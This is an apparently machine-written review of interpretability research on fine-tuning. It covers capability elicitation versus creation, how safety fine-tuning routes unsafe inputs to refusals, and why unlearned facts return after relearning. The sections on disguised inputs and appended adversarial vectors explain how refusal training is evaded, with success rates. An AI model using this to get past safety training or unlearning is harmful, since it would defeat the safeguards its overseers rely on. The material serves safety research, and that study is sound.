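Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. After pretraining on varied text about each person, the probes could read a person's attributes from the model's vectors at the person's name. After pretraining on a single version of that text, they could mostly do so only later, once the model had processed the words leading up to the attribute. A question contains the name but not those words, so the model could not retrieve the answer. Fine-tuning taught the model to answer questions but did not change how it stored facts about people the fine-tuning questions didn't cover.

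The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Vasudeva and colleagues generated new pretraining sequences throughout, with random filler and attributes in random order. This is close to giving each subject many differently worded biographies, so their success doesn't show that fine-tuning could have made facts extractable if each subject had appeared in only a single fixed text. They also found that good performance after pretraining doesn't reliably predict what fine-tuning can add. Single-layer models pretrained on 256 and 2,048 subjects both recalled the facts perfectly, but with 2,048 subjects the heads matched the construction less closely and the fine-tuned model did worse on held-out subjects.

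### What counts as a new ability

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a way to classify such cases. It defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours the model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. Training elicits a capability if it makes a behaviour in that set more reliable, and creates one if it adds a new behaviour to the set. The training method alone doesn't show which has happened, because supervised examples can contain new information and a reward can simply favour what the model already does.

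A large improvement doesn't settle it either. Li and Liu consider reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀ is the original probability of a response, R its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best new distribution is proportional to p₀ exp(R/β). For two responses *a* and *b*, this gives

> log(q_a / q_b) = log(p_a / p_b) + (R_a − R_b)/β

Suppose a correct response has probability 0.001, a common wrong one has probability 0.9, the correct one earns 1 more unit of reward, and β is 0.1. After training, the correct response is about 24 times as likely as the wrong one. A few thousand samples from the original model would probably have included the correct response, even though the model seems to have gained a new ability. Reweighting can't raise the probability of a response if it was exactly zero in the original model.

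The natural test is to sample the original model many times and see whether the right answer ever appears. This works badly for the counting tasks because their answers are short. A model that guessed a number from 0 to 40 at random would give the right count at least once in 128 attempts about 96% of the time. For such tasks, one would have to check whether the right answer appears more often than chance and varies correctly with the input.

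The clearest case of creation is probably the compiled model that learned to count *b*s when fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.1. Its source code contained no procedure for counting *b*s, and after fine-tuning it counted them correctly even when the shortcut failed. Contextual recall is harder to classify. Fine-tuning elicited facts the model could already recall from prompts with filler, but the ability to infer the attribute type from examples looks new. Vasudeva and colleagues report near-zero accuracy before fine-tuning, but they don't report a test with repeated sampling, which the criterion would require. In the case where Allen-Zhu and Li's fine-tuning failed, the model could recall the facts from the opening of a biography but not from a question, so a claim about accessible support has to specify the prompt.

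Wrapped capabilities don't fit Li and Liu's criterion well, and the same is true of other behavioural definitions. If a probe could read a count all along and brief retraining makes the model output it again, then retraining has created a capability by their criterion, at least relative to the fine-tuned model, although the model never lost it by Jain and colleagues' definition.

### Reinforcement learning after controlled pretraining

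Reinforcement learning provides a harder test, because the model learns from rewards for its own attempts without being shown the solution. Several recent studies combine it with controlled pretraining, so that researchers know which solutions the model has already seen. Most of them judge new abilities by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a pass@128 of about 72%, so training that only makes its occasional successes routine can raise pass@1 greatly but has much less effect on pass@128.

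*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning improves pass@128 only when pretraining has not covered the task heavily and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Studies that found no new abilities mostly tested mathematics and coding, which pretraining covers well, while studies that found large gains used synthetic tasks that pretraining had barely covered.

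The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model has already learned. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two supervised models and tested them with up to 512 attempts per problem. The first model had learned the component skills of a task. After reinforcement learning, it outperformed its supervised version even when both had many attempts, which suggests that it had learned to combine the skills in new ways. The second had learned the combined task directly from examples. With 32 attempts, its supervised version already matched the reinforcement-trained one, so reinforcement learning had mainly made existing solutions more likely.

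In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models compute the parity of a string of bits. The pretraining data includes both long sequences that work through the problem and short ones that do not. Reinforcement learning could make models generalise even when the researchers added noise to the data. By Li and Liu's criterion this is probably elicitation, since the model had already learned to produce the long solutions some of the time.

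The best evidence that fine-tuning can add an ability comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained models on an artificial grammar in which solving a problem means applying a series of rewriting rules, so they could check every step a model wrote. After reinforcement learning, the models solved new problems that the pretrained models rarely solved even with far more attempts. The models first became more reliable at single steps, then began to merge several steps into one valid step, and finally settled on a stable set of these shortcuts.

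Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successful answers, improved the models early on but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. Reinforcement learning did better because it concentrated on valid steps that the model could reuse, not because it explored more. But new strategies emerged only if pretraining had organised the basic steps into procedures that reinforcement learning could later compress.

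## How safety fine-tuning separates unsafe inputs, and which ones it misses

The counting experiments fine-tuned each model on a single task, so a wrapper could apply to every input in the fine-tuning data. Safety training has to be more selective, because the model should refuse some requests and keep answering the rest. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) uses an artificial version of this problem to study how a transformer tells the two kinds of request apart and why some unsafe ones get through. It uses the same small minGPT model as the counting study, which Jain and Lubana had also worked on.

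### Inputs that are unsafe only in combination

Many instructions consist of an operator, which is the task to perform, and an operand, which is the thing to perform it on. Whether an instruction is safe depends on both. For example, "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb", and "bomb" is harmless in a question about history.

In the artificial version, the operand is a string of symbols from a probabilistic context-free grammar. Each operator is a token that stands for a bijection, a rule that replaces every symbol with another and never gives two symbols the same replacement. If an operator turns *p* into *q*, *q* into *r* and *r* into *p*, then *p p r* becomes *q q p*. Every input has two operators and an operand of 15 to 25 symbols, and the correct answer is the operand after both replacements.

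To make some combinations unsafe, the researchers split the hidden symbols at the third of the grammar's six levels into two groups. Text that grows from the first group is safe with most operators, and text that grows from the second is unsafe with most. Ten operators appear in safety training, and the sizes of the researchers' sets imply this division:

| Number of operators | With text from the first group | With text from the second group |
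|---|---|---|
| 2 | Safe | Safe |
| 6 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

An input counts as safe if both operators are safe with its text, and as unsafe if both are unsafe with it. For the six operators in the middle row, the model has to take the text into account. The researchers keep two more operators out of safety training, each of which performs the same replacement as one of the ten but has its own token.

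The researchers pretrained the model on four grammars in which the same operator can stand for different replacements, so the model had to use the surrounding text to choose the right one instead of learning each operator as a fixed lookup table. Pretraining lasted 100,000 steps and gradually shifted from predicting text to predicting answers, which replaced a separate stage of instruction tuning. The resulting model followed both safe and unsafe instructions.

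Safety training then uses only the first grammar. It teaches the model to answer every unsafe input with a fixed null token, repeated for the whole length of the answer. The repeated token represents a chat model's stock refusals, which vary little between requests. Safe inputs keep their original answers.

This design largely guarantees that the model keeps the underlying abilities. Six of the ten operators are unsafe with some text and safe with other text, so a model that could no longer perform those replacements would fail on safe inputs. Only the two operators that are unsafe with any text could be lost without affecting safe inputs, and the published scores don't separate them from the others. The experiment is therefore more informative about when a model uses an ability than about whether training could have deleted it. In a short presentation of the work, Jain and colleagues say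 that such a controlled setting can help generate "plausible hypotheses".

### Three training objectives

Each training example contains an input x, a preferred answer yᵖ and a less preferred answer yˡ. For a safe input, the preferred answer is the correctly replaced text and the less preferred answer is the null token. For an unsafe input, the two are swapped. Let ℓ be the usual loss on an answer, f_θ the model being trained, and f_IT the model before safety training. The researchers compare three methods.

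Supervised safety fine-tuning uses only the preferred answers and minimises the average of

> ℓ(f_θ(x), yᵖ)

Unlearning also rewards the model for assigning a low probability to the other answer. It minimises the average of

> ℓ(f_θ(x), yᵖ) − γ ℓ(f_θ(x), yˡ)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) measures progress relative to the earlier model. It maximises the average of

> log σ( β[ℓ(f_IT(x), yᵖ) − ℓ(f_θ(x), yᵖ)] − γ[ℓ(f_IT(x), yˡ) − ℓ(f_θ(x), yˡ)] )

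The first square bracket is the amount by which the loss on the preferred answer has fallen since safety training began, and the second is the same quantity for the other answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and γ is 0.01, the loss on the preferred answer has fallen by 4, and the loss on the other has risen by 10. The expression inside σ is then 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62. As σ approaches 1, further progress on that example barely improves the objective.

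Unlearning can increase the loss on the unwanted answer indefinitely, but the researchers keep γ at 0.1 or 0.01. Their version of DPO is also unusual. Standard DPO weights both bracketed terms equally, whereas theirs sets γ to a tenth or a fiftieth of β, so it mainly trains the model towards the preferred answer.

The researchers trained a model with each method for 10,000 steps at two maximum learning rates, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, which they call medium and small. In the counting study, 10⁻⁴ was the large rate for grammar-trained models, the one most likely to damage an old ability. On ordinary tests, all six models had at least 98.6% accuracy on safe inputs and at least 99.6% accuracy in producing null tokens on unsafe ones. Any important differences between the models must therefore be in their internals or in how they handle inputs unlike those in training.

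### Separate clusters of activations

Jain and colleagues first check whether safe and unsafe inputs produce different activations, the vectors that a layer outputs. They take these from the MLP in each block, around the point where the model begins its answer. They compute the average vector for safe inputs, μ_S, and for unsafe inputs, μ_U. For an input with activation a, they define

> τ = ‖a − μ_U‖ − ‖a − μ_S‖

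τ is an input's distance to the unsafe average minus its distance to the safe one, so it should be positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones. If the safe average were at 0 on a line and the unsafe one at 10, an input at 2 would have τ = 8 − 2 = 6.

After safety training, the two groups separated clearly in the deeper layers. The gap between their average τ values was larger with DPO and unlearning than with supervised training, and DPO produced a larger gap at the medium learning rate than at the small one.

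This measure requires labels to compute the averages, and it depends on the scale of the activations, since doubling every vector would double τ. The researchers also ran k-means, which groups points without labels. It recovered the safe and unsafe groups in the later layers, most reliably for the stronger methods. They then computed the Fisher criterion, which doesn't depend on scale because it divides the variation between groups by the variation within them, and found that it too rose with safety training.

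The model has to output the null token for one group of inputs and ordinary symbols for the other, so the two groups' activations must differ just before the output. The clusters confirm that the model distinguishes the groups internally, but they don't show how.

The shape of the clusters is more informative. For each group, the researchers computed a covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary around their average, and split this variation into perpendicular directions. In the DPO model at the medium rate, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones. During training, this share grew for unsafe inputs but changed little for safe ones.

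That pattern makes sense if the model represents refusal as one quantity whose strength varies between inputs. Unsafe inputs all need the same answer, while activations for safe inputs have to keep varying in many directions because those inputs need many different answers. At one point the paper describes the unsafe cluster as less spread out, but the cluster's leading singular value grew, so the variation became more concentrated in one direction and did not necessarily shrink overall.

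### Where the weight change writes

To explain the clusters, Jain and colleagues examine the weights. Each MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function called GELU between them. The first matrix turns a vector of 192 numbers into one of 768, and the second turns it back into 192. The analysis concentrates on the first matrix in the last two blocks, where clustering was strongest. If W_IT is this matrix before safety training and W_ST the same matrix afterwards, the safety transformation is

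> ΔW = W_ST − W_IT

The researchers use singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, in order of decreasing strength. Each part measures how much of the pattern vᵢ the input contains, multiplies the result by σᵢ, and writes that amount in the output direction uᵢ. The vectors vᵢ therefore describe what ΔW responds to, and the vectors uᵢ describe where it writes. (These σᵢ are numbers that belong to the matrix and have nothing to do with the function σ in DPO.)

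A matrix W can only produce outputs in its column space. The null space of its transpose, Wᵀ, contains the directions perpendicular to that space, which W cannot produce. The researchers measure how far each direction uᵢ of ΔW lies in the null space of W_ITᵀ by taking the sine of the angle between uᵢ and the column space of W_IT. The sine is 0 if W_IT could already produce uᵢ, and 1 if uᵢ is perpendicular to every output of W_IT.

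The sines were very high in the safety-trained models and increased gradually over training. High values alone are unremarkable, though. W_IT receives only 192 numbers, so its outputs span at most 192 of the 768 available dimensions, and the null space contains at least the other 576. A random direction would have about three quarters of its squared length in the null space, giving a sine of about 0.87.

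The comparison with a control is therefore more important than the absolute value. The control was another copy of the model, fine-tuned to keep following instructions, with no null tokens. Its weight change lay much less in new directions, so not all further training produces the same pattern. But unlike the safety-trained models, the control had no new kind of answer to learn. It therefore doesn't rule out that the weight change might also lie in new directions if a model learned to output the null token for an arbitrary, harmless group of inputs.

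The result also held for the second MLP matrix, which turns 768 numbers into 192. A matrix of this shape can usually reach every output direction, so strictly speaking it may have no null space. The researchers define the column space as the leading directions that account for 99% of the matrix's total squared strength, so the "null space" here consists of directions that the old weights produce only faintly. Because there is no large block of unreachable dimensions, the layer's size explains less of this result.

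### Which inputs trigger the change

ΔW can separate the activations of different inputs only if it shifts them differently, so the researchers measure how strongly each input activates it. They take the vector that enters the MLP at the last symbol of the text, where the model predicts the first symbol of its answer, and rescale it to a vector a of length 1. They then compute σᵢvᵢᵀa, which is how much the i-th component of ΔW contributes.

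The leading directions of ΔW contributed substantially for unsafe inputs and almost nothing for safe ones. The difference was clearer with DPO than with supervised training, and clearer at the larger learning rate. It also grew across training checkpoints from step 100 to step 10,000. A subset of neurons lined up closely with v₁, the leading input direction, and these neurons changed the activations of unsafe inputs much more than those of safe ones.

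In the final blocks, ΔW thus does almost nothing to safe inputs but adds a new component to unsafe ones. Safety training also changed the earlier blocks, which may have already marked unsafe combinations in the vector that enters block five or six. The analysis shows that the late blocks treat safe and unsafe inputs differently, but it doesn't locate where the model first combines the operators with the text to recognise an unsafe input.

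### A worked example

Jain and colleagues summarise their finding by saying that safety training aligns unsafe inputs with the weights' null space. For a weight matrix W, their measurements concern the null space of Wᵀ, which contains output directions. The null space of W itself contains the inputs that W turns into zero, so a reader who has that one in mind could wrongly take the summary to mean that the network erases the unsafe signal.

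Let the old weights be a 3-by-2 matrix that copies its two inputs and leaves the third output at zero:

> W = [1 0; 0 1; 0 0]

The semicolons separate the rows. The first input number represents the content of the request, and the second is positive only when the combination is unsafe. The old weights can never produce anything in the third output, so the null space of Wᵀ consists of the direction (0, 0, 1). Suppose safety training adds

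> ΔW = [0 0; 0 0; 0 2]

This change responds only to the second input number and writes only to the third output.

| Input x | Old output, Wx | Added part, ΔWx | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, (3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Unsafe, (3, 1) | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (3, 1, 2) |

The safe input passes through unchanged. The unsafe input gains a third component, which a later layer can read to produce the null token. But its original output, (3, 1), is still in the first two positions, so this layer has not removed the information needed for the ordinary answer.

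The added component also explains the clusters, because it increases the distance between the two outputs from 1 before safety training to √5 (about 2.24) afterwards.

Erasing the unsafe signal would require a different change. To turn (3, 1, 0) into (3, 0, 0), ΔW would have to subtract 1 from the second output, which is a direction that W already uses. Cancelling an old output always means writing in the old column space. In general, if ΔW writes only into the null space of Wᵀ, then WᵀΔW = 0, and so

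> Wᵀ(W + ΔW)x = WᵀWx for every input x.

The right-hand side contains only the old weights. Projecting the new output onto the old column space therefore recovers the old output exactly.

This argument has limits in a real network. The measured directions are only mostly new, so ΔW may also alter part of the old output. In the example, the new component has its own position, but a trained model spreads the new directions over many positions, so GELU, which acts on each of the 768 numbers separately, mixes old and new. Later layers can then discard whatever they don't use.

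The researchers compared the safety-trained model's activations with the original model's at each layer. For unsafe inputs, the activations pointed further outside the original space with each layer, and this drift was larger for the stronger methods. Safe inputs didn't show the same trend. However, the angle from the original space was larger for directions that carried little of the variation than for the leading ones, and a vector can point mostly in a new direction while keeping its old component at full size. The drift therefore doesn't show whether the ordinary answer survives in the deep layers when the model refuses. A linear probe like the one in the counting study could test this, but the safety study doesn't report one.

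Like the wrapper in the counting experiments, safety training in this model adds something small to a computation that mostly still runs. The counting wrapper adjusted the old answer, whereas the safety wrapper detects when a condition holds and then adds a signal that leads to a different answer.

### Lower sensitivity on unsafe inputs

Jain and colleagues also measure how much the model's output changes when its input changes slightly. For each input, they take the score of the most likely next token and compute the length of the score's gradient with respect to the input vectors. This length is the local Lipschitz constant. If it is 0.5, moving the input by a small distance of 0.1 changes the score by at most about 0.05.

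Safety training lowered this number for unsafe inputs, most of all with DPO and unlearning, and raised it for safe ones. This is expected because the right response to an unsafe input is always the same null token, while the right response to a safe input changes with every symbol.

The researchers infer that attacks should be harder to construct against the stronger methods. The inference is reasonable for attacks that make tiny adjustments to an input, but it has two weaknesses. First, a refusal fails when another token scores higher than the null token, and a steady score for the null token doesn't guarantee a steady gap between the two. Second, an attacker can disguise an unsafe input by changing it a great deal, for example by replacing a whole operator, and a local measure is of little use for predicting the effects of such large changes.

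### Inputs that evade the transformation

The researchers construct three kinds of disguised input by changing how they sample operators and text:

- With mixed operators, one of the two operators is safe with the text and the other is unsafe.
- With mixed text, the text grows from a common ancestor of the two groups of hidden symbols, so it contains safe and unsafe material. The operators are safe with one kind and unsafe with the other.
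- With a held-out operator, one of the two operators is a token that safety training never used, although it performs the same replacement as a familiar one.

The first two imitate requests that combine a harmless task with a harmful one. The third imitates a request in a form that safety training didn't cover, such as another language.

The next table shows how accurately each model followed the instruction, in percent, when it should have given the null token.

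| Training method and learning rate | Ordinary unsafe input | Mixed operators | Mixed text | Held-out operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Supervised, medium | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO, small | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| DPO, medium | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning, small | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Unlearning, medium | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

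With DPO at the medium rate, success ranged from 31.5% for mixed operators to 97.2% for mixed text. Success here is the share of answer symbols that were correct, not the share of inputs on which the disguise worked.

On ordinary unsafe inputs, the DPO model at the medium rate produced null tokens with 99.6% accuracy but also followed the instruction with 11.8% accuracy, and these scores add up to more than 100%. The paper doesn't explain this. Most likely the researchers gave the model the earlier symbols of the target answer and asked it only for the next one, as in training. In the instruction test, the model would then see a partly completed forbidden answer and sometimes continue it. If so, the figures probably overstate how often a model would produce a forbidden answer without help, and the 31.5% should be compared with 11.8% rather than zero.

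The table also shows that stronger safety training helped against some disguises but not others. Moving from the small to the medium learning rate made DPO and unlearning much more resistant to mixed operators, but slightly more vulnerable to mixed text and held-out operators. So the models that separated familiar inputs most clearly had not learned a rule that covered more cases.

It is debatable whether a model that answers a mixed input has made a mistake. In safety training, the two operators in an input were always both safe or both unsafe, so the data never specified what to do when they differed. Mixed text has the same ambiguity. The held-out operators provide the clearest evidence of a mistake, because they mean the same as operators the model had learned to treat as unsafe. A model that had learned the rule in terms of what operators do would treat both sets as unsafe.

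Oddly, pairing an unsafe operator with an unfamiliar one evaded the safety fine-tuning much more effectively than pairing it with a safe one. The medium-rate DPO model followed the instruction with 96.1% accuracy when the other operator was held out, compared with 31.5% when it was safe. Perhaps the model had learned to look for particular pairs of tokens, and an unknown token prevented any match. The texts may also have differed, since the inputs with held-out operators in the researchers' plots use text from the mostly safe group, which could itself have made a refusal less likely.

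### Why the disguises work

Jain and colleagues repeat their internal measurements on the disguised inputs that succeeded. The clusters move closer together, and more so for mixed text and held-out operators than for mixed operators, the weaker disguise. Sensitivity rises towards the level for safe inputs, although the two distributions don't fully merge. The vectors entering the MLP overlap little with the leading input directions of ΔW. For mixed text, the contribution of ΔW is essentially the same as for safe inputs.

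In the worked example, a disguised version of the unsafe input might reach the layer as (3, 0.1), with the same content but most of the unsafe signal missing. ΔW then adds only 0.2 to the third output, giving (3, 0.1, 0.2). This is about 0.22 from the safe output, (3, 0, 0), and about 2.01 from the unsafe one, (3, 1, 2), so τ ≈ 2.01 − 0.22 = 1.79, which is positive, as for a safe input. A later layer that blocks the ordinary answer when the third component is large would not block it here.

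The resemblance is less surprising because the researchers analysed only successful disguises. If a model is about to answer an input normally, the activations in its final layers are bound to roughly resemble those for other inputs it answers normally. Comparing successful and failed disguises of the same type would have been more revealing, especially if activations in the early blocks had predicted which ones would succeed.

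In a further experiment, the researchers added between one and ten extra vectors to the end of an unsafe input and adjusted them over ten steps of gradient descent to make the model follow the instruction. Using more vectors made the attack stronger and moved both the activations and the model's sensitivity steadily closer to those for safe inputs. This is the pattern we would expect if attacks work by evading ΔW.

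Even so, these are correlations. ΔW might fail to respond because the late blocks don't recognise a disguised input, or because earlier blocks have already processed it as safe. The researchers don't report a direct test of the explanation, which would involve taking a successful disguised input, adding the component ΔW would have written for the undisguised version, and checking whether the null token returns.

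### Alternative task tokens in the counting study

The counting study ran a simpler version of the held-out operator test, using three task tokens that all meant "count". After fine-tuning with one of the tokens, the model stopped counting *a*s when given that token but still counted them when given the other two, provided that requests to count *b*s had been frequent enough in pretraining.

Jain and colleagues attribute this condition to pretraining, where only the first token ever appeared with *b* or *c*. If requests for *b*s were common, treating the first token differently from the others helped the model during pretraining. If they were rare, all three tokens appeared almost exclusively with *a* and were nearly interchangeable, so changing how the model handled one was likely to affect how it handled the others.

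By this reasoning, safety training on one operator should have carried over to a held-out operator with the same meaning, but it mostly didn't. The training data may explain the difference. In the counting study, the fine-tuning data contained only one task, so training put no pressure on the model to preserve its behaviour on anything else. Safety training mixed safe and unsafe inputs, so the model had to distinguish them to succeed, which may have led it to rely on the exact tokens. The paper also doesn't specify whether a held-out operator matched its familiar counterpart in all four pretraining grammars. If it matched in only one, pretraining provided less evidence that the two were equivalent.

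### Scaling the change up and down

Most of the evidence about ΔW comes from observing a trained model. To test its effect directly, the researchers varied its size, using weights of the form

> W_IT + αΔW

with α between 0 and 1.5. At α = 0 this is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the safety-trained one, so only the other values provide new information. If ΔW specifically steers unsafe inputs towards refusal, changing α should affect those inputs and leave safe ones alone.

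As α increased, even beyond 1, the two clusters moved further apart, the unsafe cluster became more dominated by a single direction, and sensitivity fell further for unsafe inputs. In the model with supervised safety training, values above 1 also made disguised inputs less successful, with little loss of accuracy on safe inputs. This benefit did not appear with DPO or unlearning.

The worked example suggests that scaling could help only if ΔW already responds to a disguised input, and strongly enough for the scaled response to trigger a refusal. Suppose a later layer outputs the null token whenever the third component exceeds 1. A disguised input of (3, 0.4) gets a third component of 0.8 and passes. With α = 1.5, the component rises to 1.2 and the model refuses, while a safe input still gets 0. But a better disguise, such as (3, 0.1), reaches only 0.3 after scaling and still passes. This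 could be why DPO gained nothing from scaling, since its ΔW barely reacted to successful disguises.

The researchers describe the test as moving between two whole models, which suggests that they scaled the change in every weight. The test therefore supports the claim that the overall weight change from safety training produces the refusals, but it doesn't show that the MLP matrices are responsible.

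The changes also transferred between methods. When the researchers gradually moved from the supervised model's weights to the unlearning model's, disguised inputs succeeded steadily less often and accuracy on safe inputs stayed high. Adding a ΔW from a stronger method to the supervised model had a similar effect. The methods evidently led to compatible solutions, even though their objectives differ.

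Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, applied a related idea to a different problem, the loss of safety when someone fine-tunes a model further. They used DPO to train Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests. They found that they needed at least six leading directions of the weight change in each matrix to reproduce the trained model's safety. They then added 1.25 times the weight change along those directions to the model, making it 2.25 times as strong without further training.

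When the researchers then fine-tuned the model on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, it complied with 7% of harmful test requests, compared with 52% without the extra scaling. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, it complied with 0% instead of 11%, and accuracy on the problems fell only from 37.1% to 36.5%. The scaling was less effective against data designed to give the model a new, fully obedient identity, reducing compliance from 84.3% to 42.3%.

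However, these leading directions may not be specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that, in five Llama and Qwen models, the leading directions of the models' safety updates amplified the effects of both useful and harmful fine-tuning. In large models, any weight change along those directions may simply affect behaviour more than a change along others.

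## Whether suppression rests on one shared mechanism or several

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge or skills from a model, usually a whole set of facts at once. Retraining the model on some of those facts often restores the rest, even when none of them gives any clue to another. This would make sense if unlearning had put a single wrapper over the whole set.

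Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this with facts such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They applied unlearning to Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 of the facts it was meant to forget, then tested it on 157 others. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so the retraining couldn't have taught the model the missing answers. This precaution matters because some unlearning tests put substantial new information into the model, as Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. With every unlearning method Deeb and Roger tried, the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining.

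Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning fully removes this fact, it should produce the same weights in either case, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

> I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the model's weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. By this standard, most of the facts were still in the weights.

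### Layered unlearning

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, propose that unlearning adds an inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses the answers but leaves the underlying information in place. If a single inhibitor covers all the unlearned information, retraining on any part of that information disables the inhibitor for all of it. Such an inhibitor would resemble the wrappers that pruning revealed in the counting models, but would cover many abilities at once.

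To test this idea, they designed a procedure meant to create several inhibitors. They divide the material into parts, called folds, and unlearn them cumulatively. At each stage, they also train the model to keep the folds it has not yet reached. With three folds, A, B and C, and a set R of other abilities that the model should always keep, the stages are:

| Stage | Forget | Keep | Expected inhibitor |
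|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, R | One that covers A |
| 2 | A, B | C, R | One that covers A and B |
| 3 | A, B, C | R | One that covers all three |

In the first stage, an inhibitor that suppressed all three folds would make the model fail on B and C, so the model has to suppress A alone. If the later stages add the inhibitors in the table, relearning C should disable only the last inhibitor, and A and B should stay suppressed. Relearning B should disable the last two inhibitors and bring back C but not A. Relearning A should disable all three inhibitors.

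The second stage could also produce an inhibitor for B alone, since A is already suppressed. Relearning A would then leave B suppressed, and the barrier would work in both directions. Qian and colleagues say the outcome depends on the unlearning method. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because either result would fit it.

### Clusters on a plane

In the first toy test, a classifier must distinguish small clusters of points on a plane from a uniform background. Sets A, B and R contain five clusters each. The classifier has 144 weights, each controlling a smooth bump at one point of a 12-by-12 grid, plus one that raises or lowers every score equally. Unlearning trains it to label the points in A and B as background while still recognising R. Relearning restores the original labels for one of the forgotten sets.

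The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs. The retain score covers both recognising R and labelling the background correctly.

| Unlearning | Relearned set | A | B | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary | None | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Layered | None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary | A | – | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Layered | A | – | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary | B | 0.93 | – | 0.80 |
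| Layered | B | 0.30 | – | 0.86 |

After ordinary unlearning, relearning either set, A or B, restored the other. After layered unlearning, relearning A still restored B, but relearning B brought A back to only 0.30.

Each weight belongs to a place on the plane, so the researchers could see how this happened. They drew a version with A in the centre and B in a ring around it. In the first stage, the central weights fell, which suppressed A, and the surrounding weights rose, which protected B. The second stage lowered the classifier's scores for B but kept the contrast between centre and ring. Relearning B then raised the scores in the ring without bringing those in the centre back above the threshold.

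Some of the recovery after ordinary unlearning may not be specific to A. When the classifier relearned B, its retain score fell to 0.80, lower than before any unlearning. It had probably started to label more of the background as clusters, which would also make it get more of A right. A control classifier that learned B and R but never A would show how much training on B by itself helps with A, but Qian and colleagues don't report one.

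### A language with three tokens

The second test uses a transformer with one attention layer, no MLP and 4,288 parameters. It learns eight-token sequences made from *a*, *b* and *r*. After *a* or *b*, the next token is *r* with probability 0.9. After *r*, it is *a* or *b* with probability 0.475 each. Task A is to predict what follows *a*, and task B is to predict what follows *b*. Unlearning trains the model to give all three tokens equal probability after *a* and *b*, but the model must keep its predictions for what follows *r*.

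The model's accuracy on A and B fell from 0.91 to about 0.33, which is chance level, after unlearning. After ordinary unlearning, relearning one task raised accuracy on the other to about 0.77, recovering three quarters of the loss. After layered unlearning, accuracy on the other task rose to only about 0.52, recovering a third of the loss. Layered unlearning limited this recovery equally well whichever task the model relearned.

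A third of the lost accuracy still returned, so Qian and colleagues go too far in suggesting that layering produced fully independent inhibitors here. The tasks are also much less independent than Deeb and Roger's facts. The right prediction is *r* after both *a* and *b*, so relearning to predict *r* after *b* directly helps with *a*.

To find which part of the network provides the resistance, the researchers replaced parts of the ordinary unlearned model with the corresponding parts of the layered one, then repeated the relearning. They divided the weights into three groups. The query and key weights determine where attention goes, the value and output weights determine what it moves, and the embedding and unembedding weights convert tokens into vectors and back.

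| Parts taken from the layered model | B after relearning A | A after relearning B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Embedding and unembedding | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Value and output | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Query and key | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| All attention weights | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Everything | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Replacing the attention weights reproduced nearly all of the resistance, and the query and key weights contributed the most. None of the swaps changed accuracy much before relearning. The two models therefore behaved alike and had largely interchangeable parts, but they responded differently to further training.

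A model with no attention layer showed little or no transfer between the tasks. Qian and colleagues think this suggests that attention plays a role in forming inhibitors. A simpler possibility is that the two tasks share very little without attention. The tokens *a* and *b* have separate vectors, and only the final conversion into scores is common to both. If attention is the main thing the tasks share, training on one could affect the other mainly through attention, whether or not attention contains an inhibitor.

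The researchers say they can't fully explain the result, and they leave open how attention makes the model resistant. Attention's role is surprising because the next token depends only on the current one, so the model has no need to use earlier tokens. They also don't isolate an inhibitor, for instance by finding a component whose removal restores both tasks at once.

### Separate inhibitors or different depths

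A single shared mechanism could produce the one-way barrier. Suppose a model answers correctly on A or B whenever the corresponding score is above zero. Both scores start at 3, and unlearning pushes them to −3. A and B overlap, so a change in one score moves the other 80% as far in the same direction, unless training holds the other in place.

| Step | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 |
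| Ordinary unlearning of A and B | −3 | −3 |
| Ordinary unlearning, then relearning B | 1.8 | 3 |
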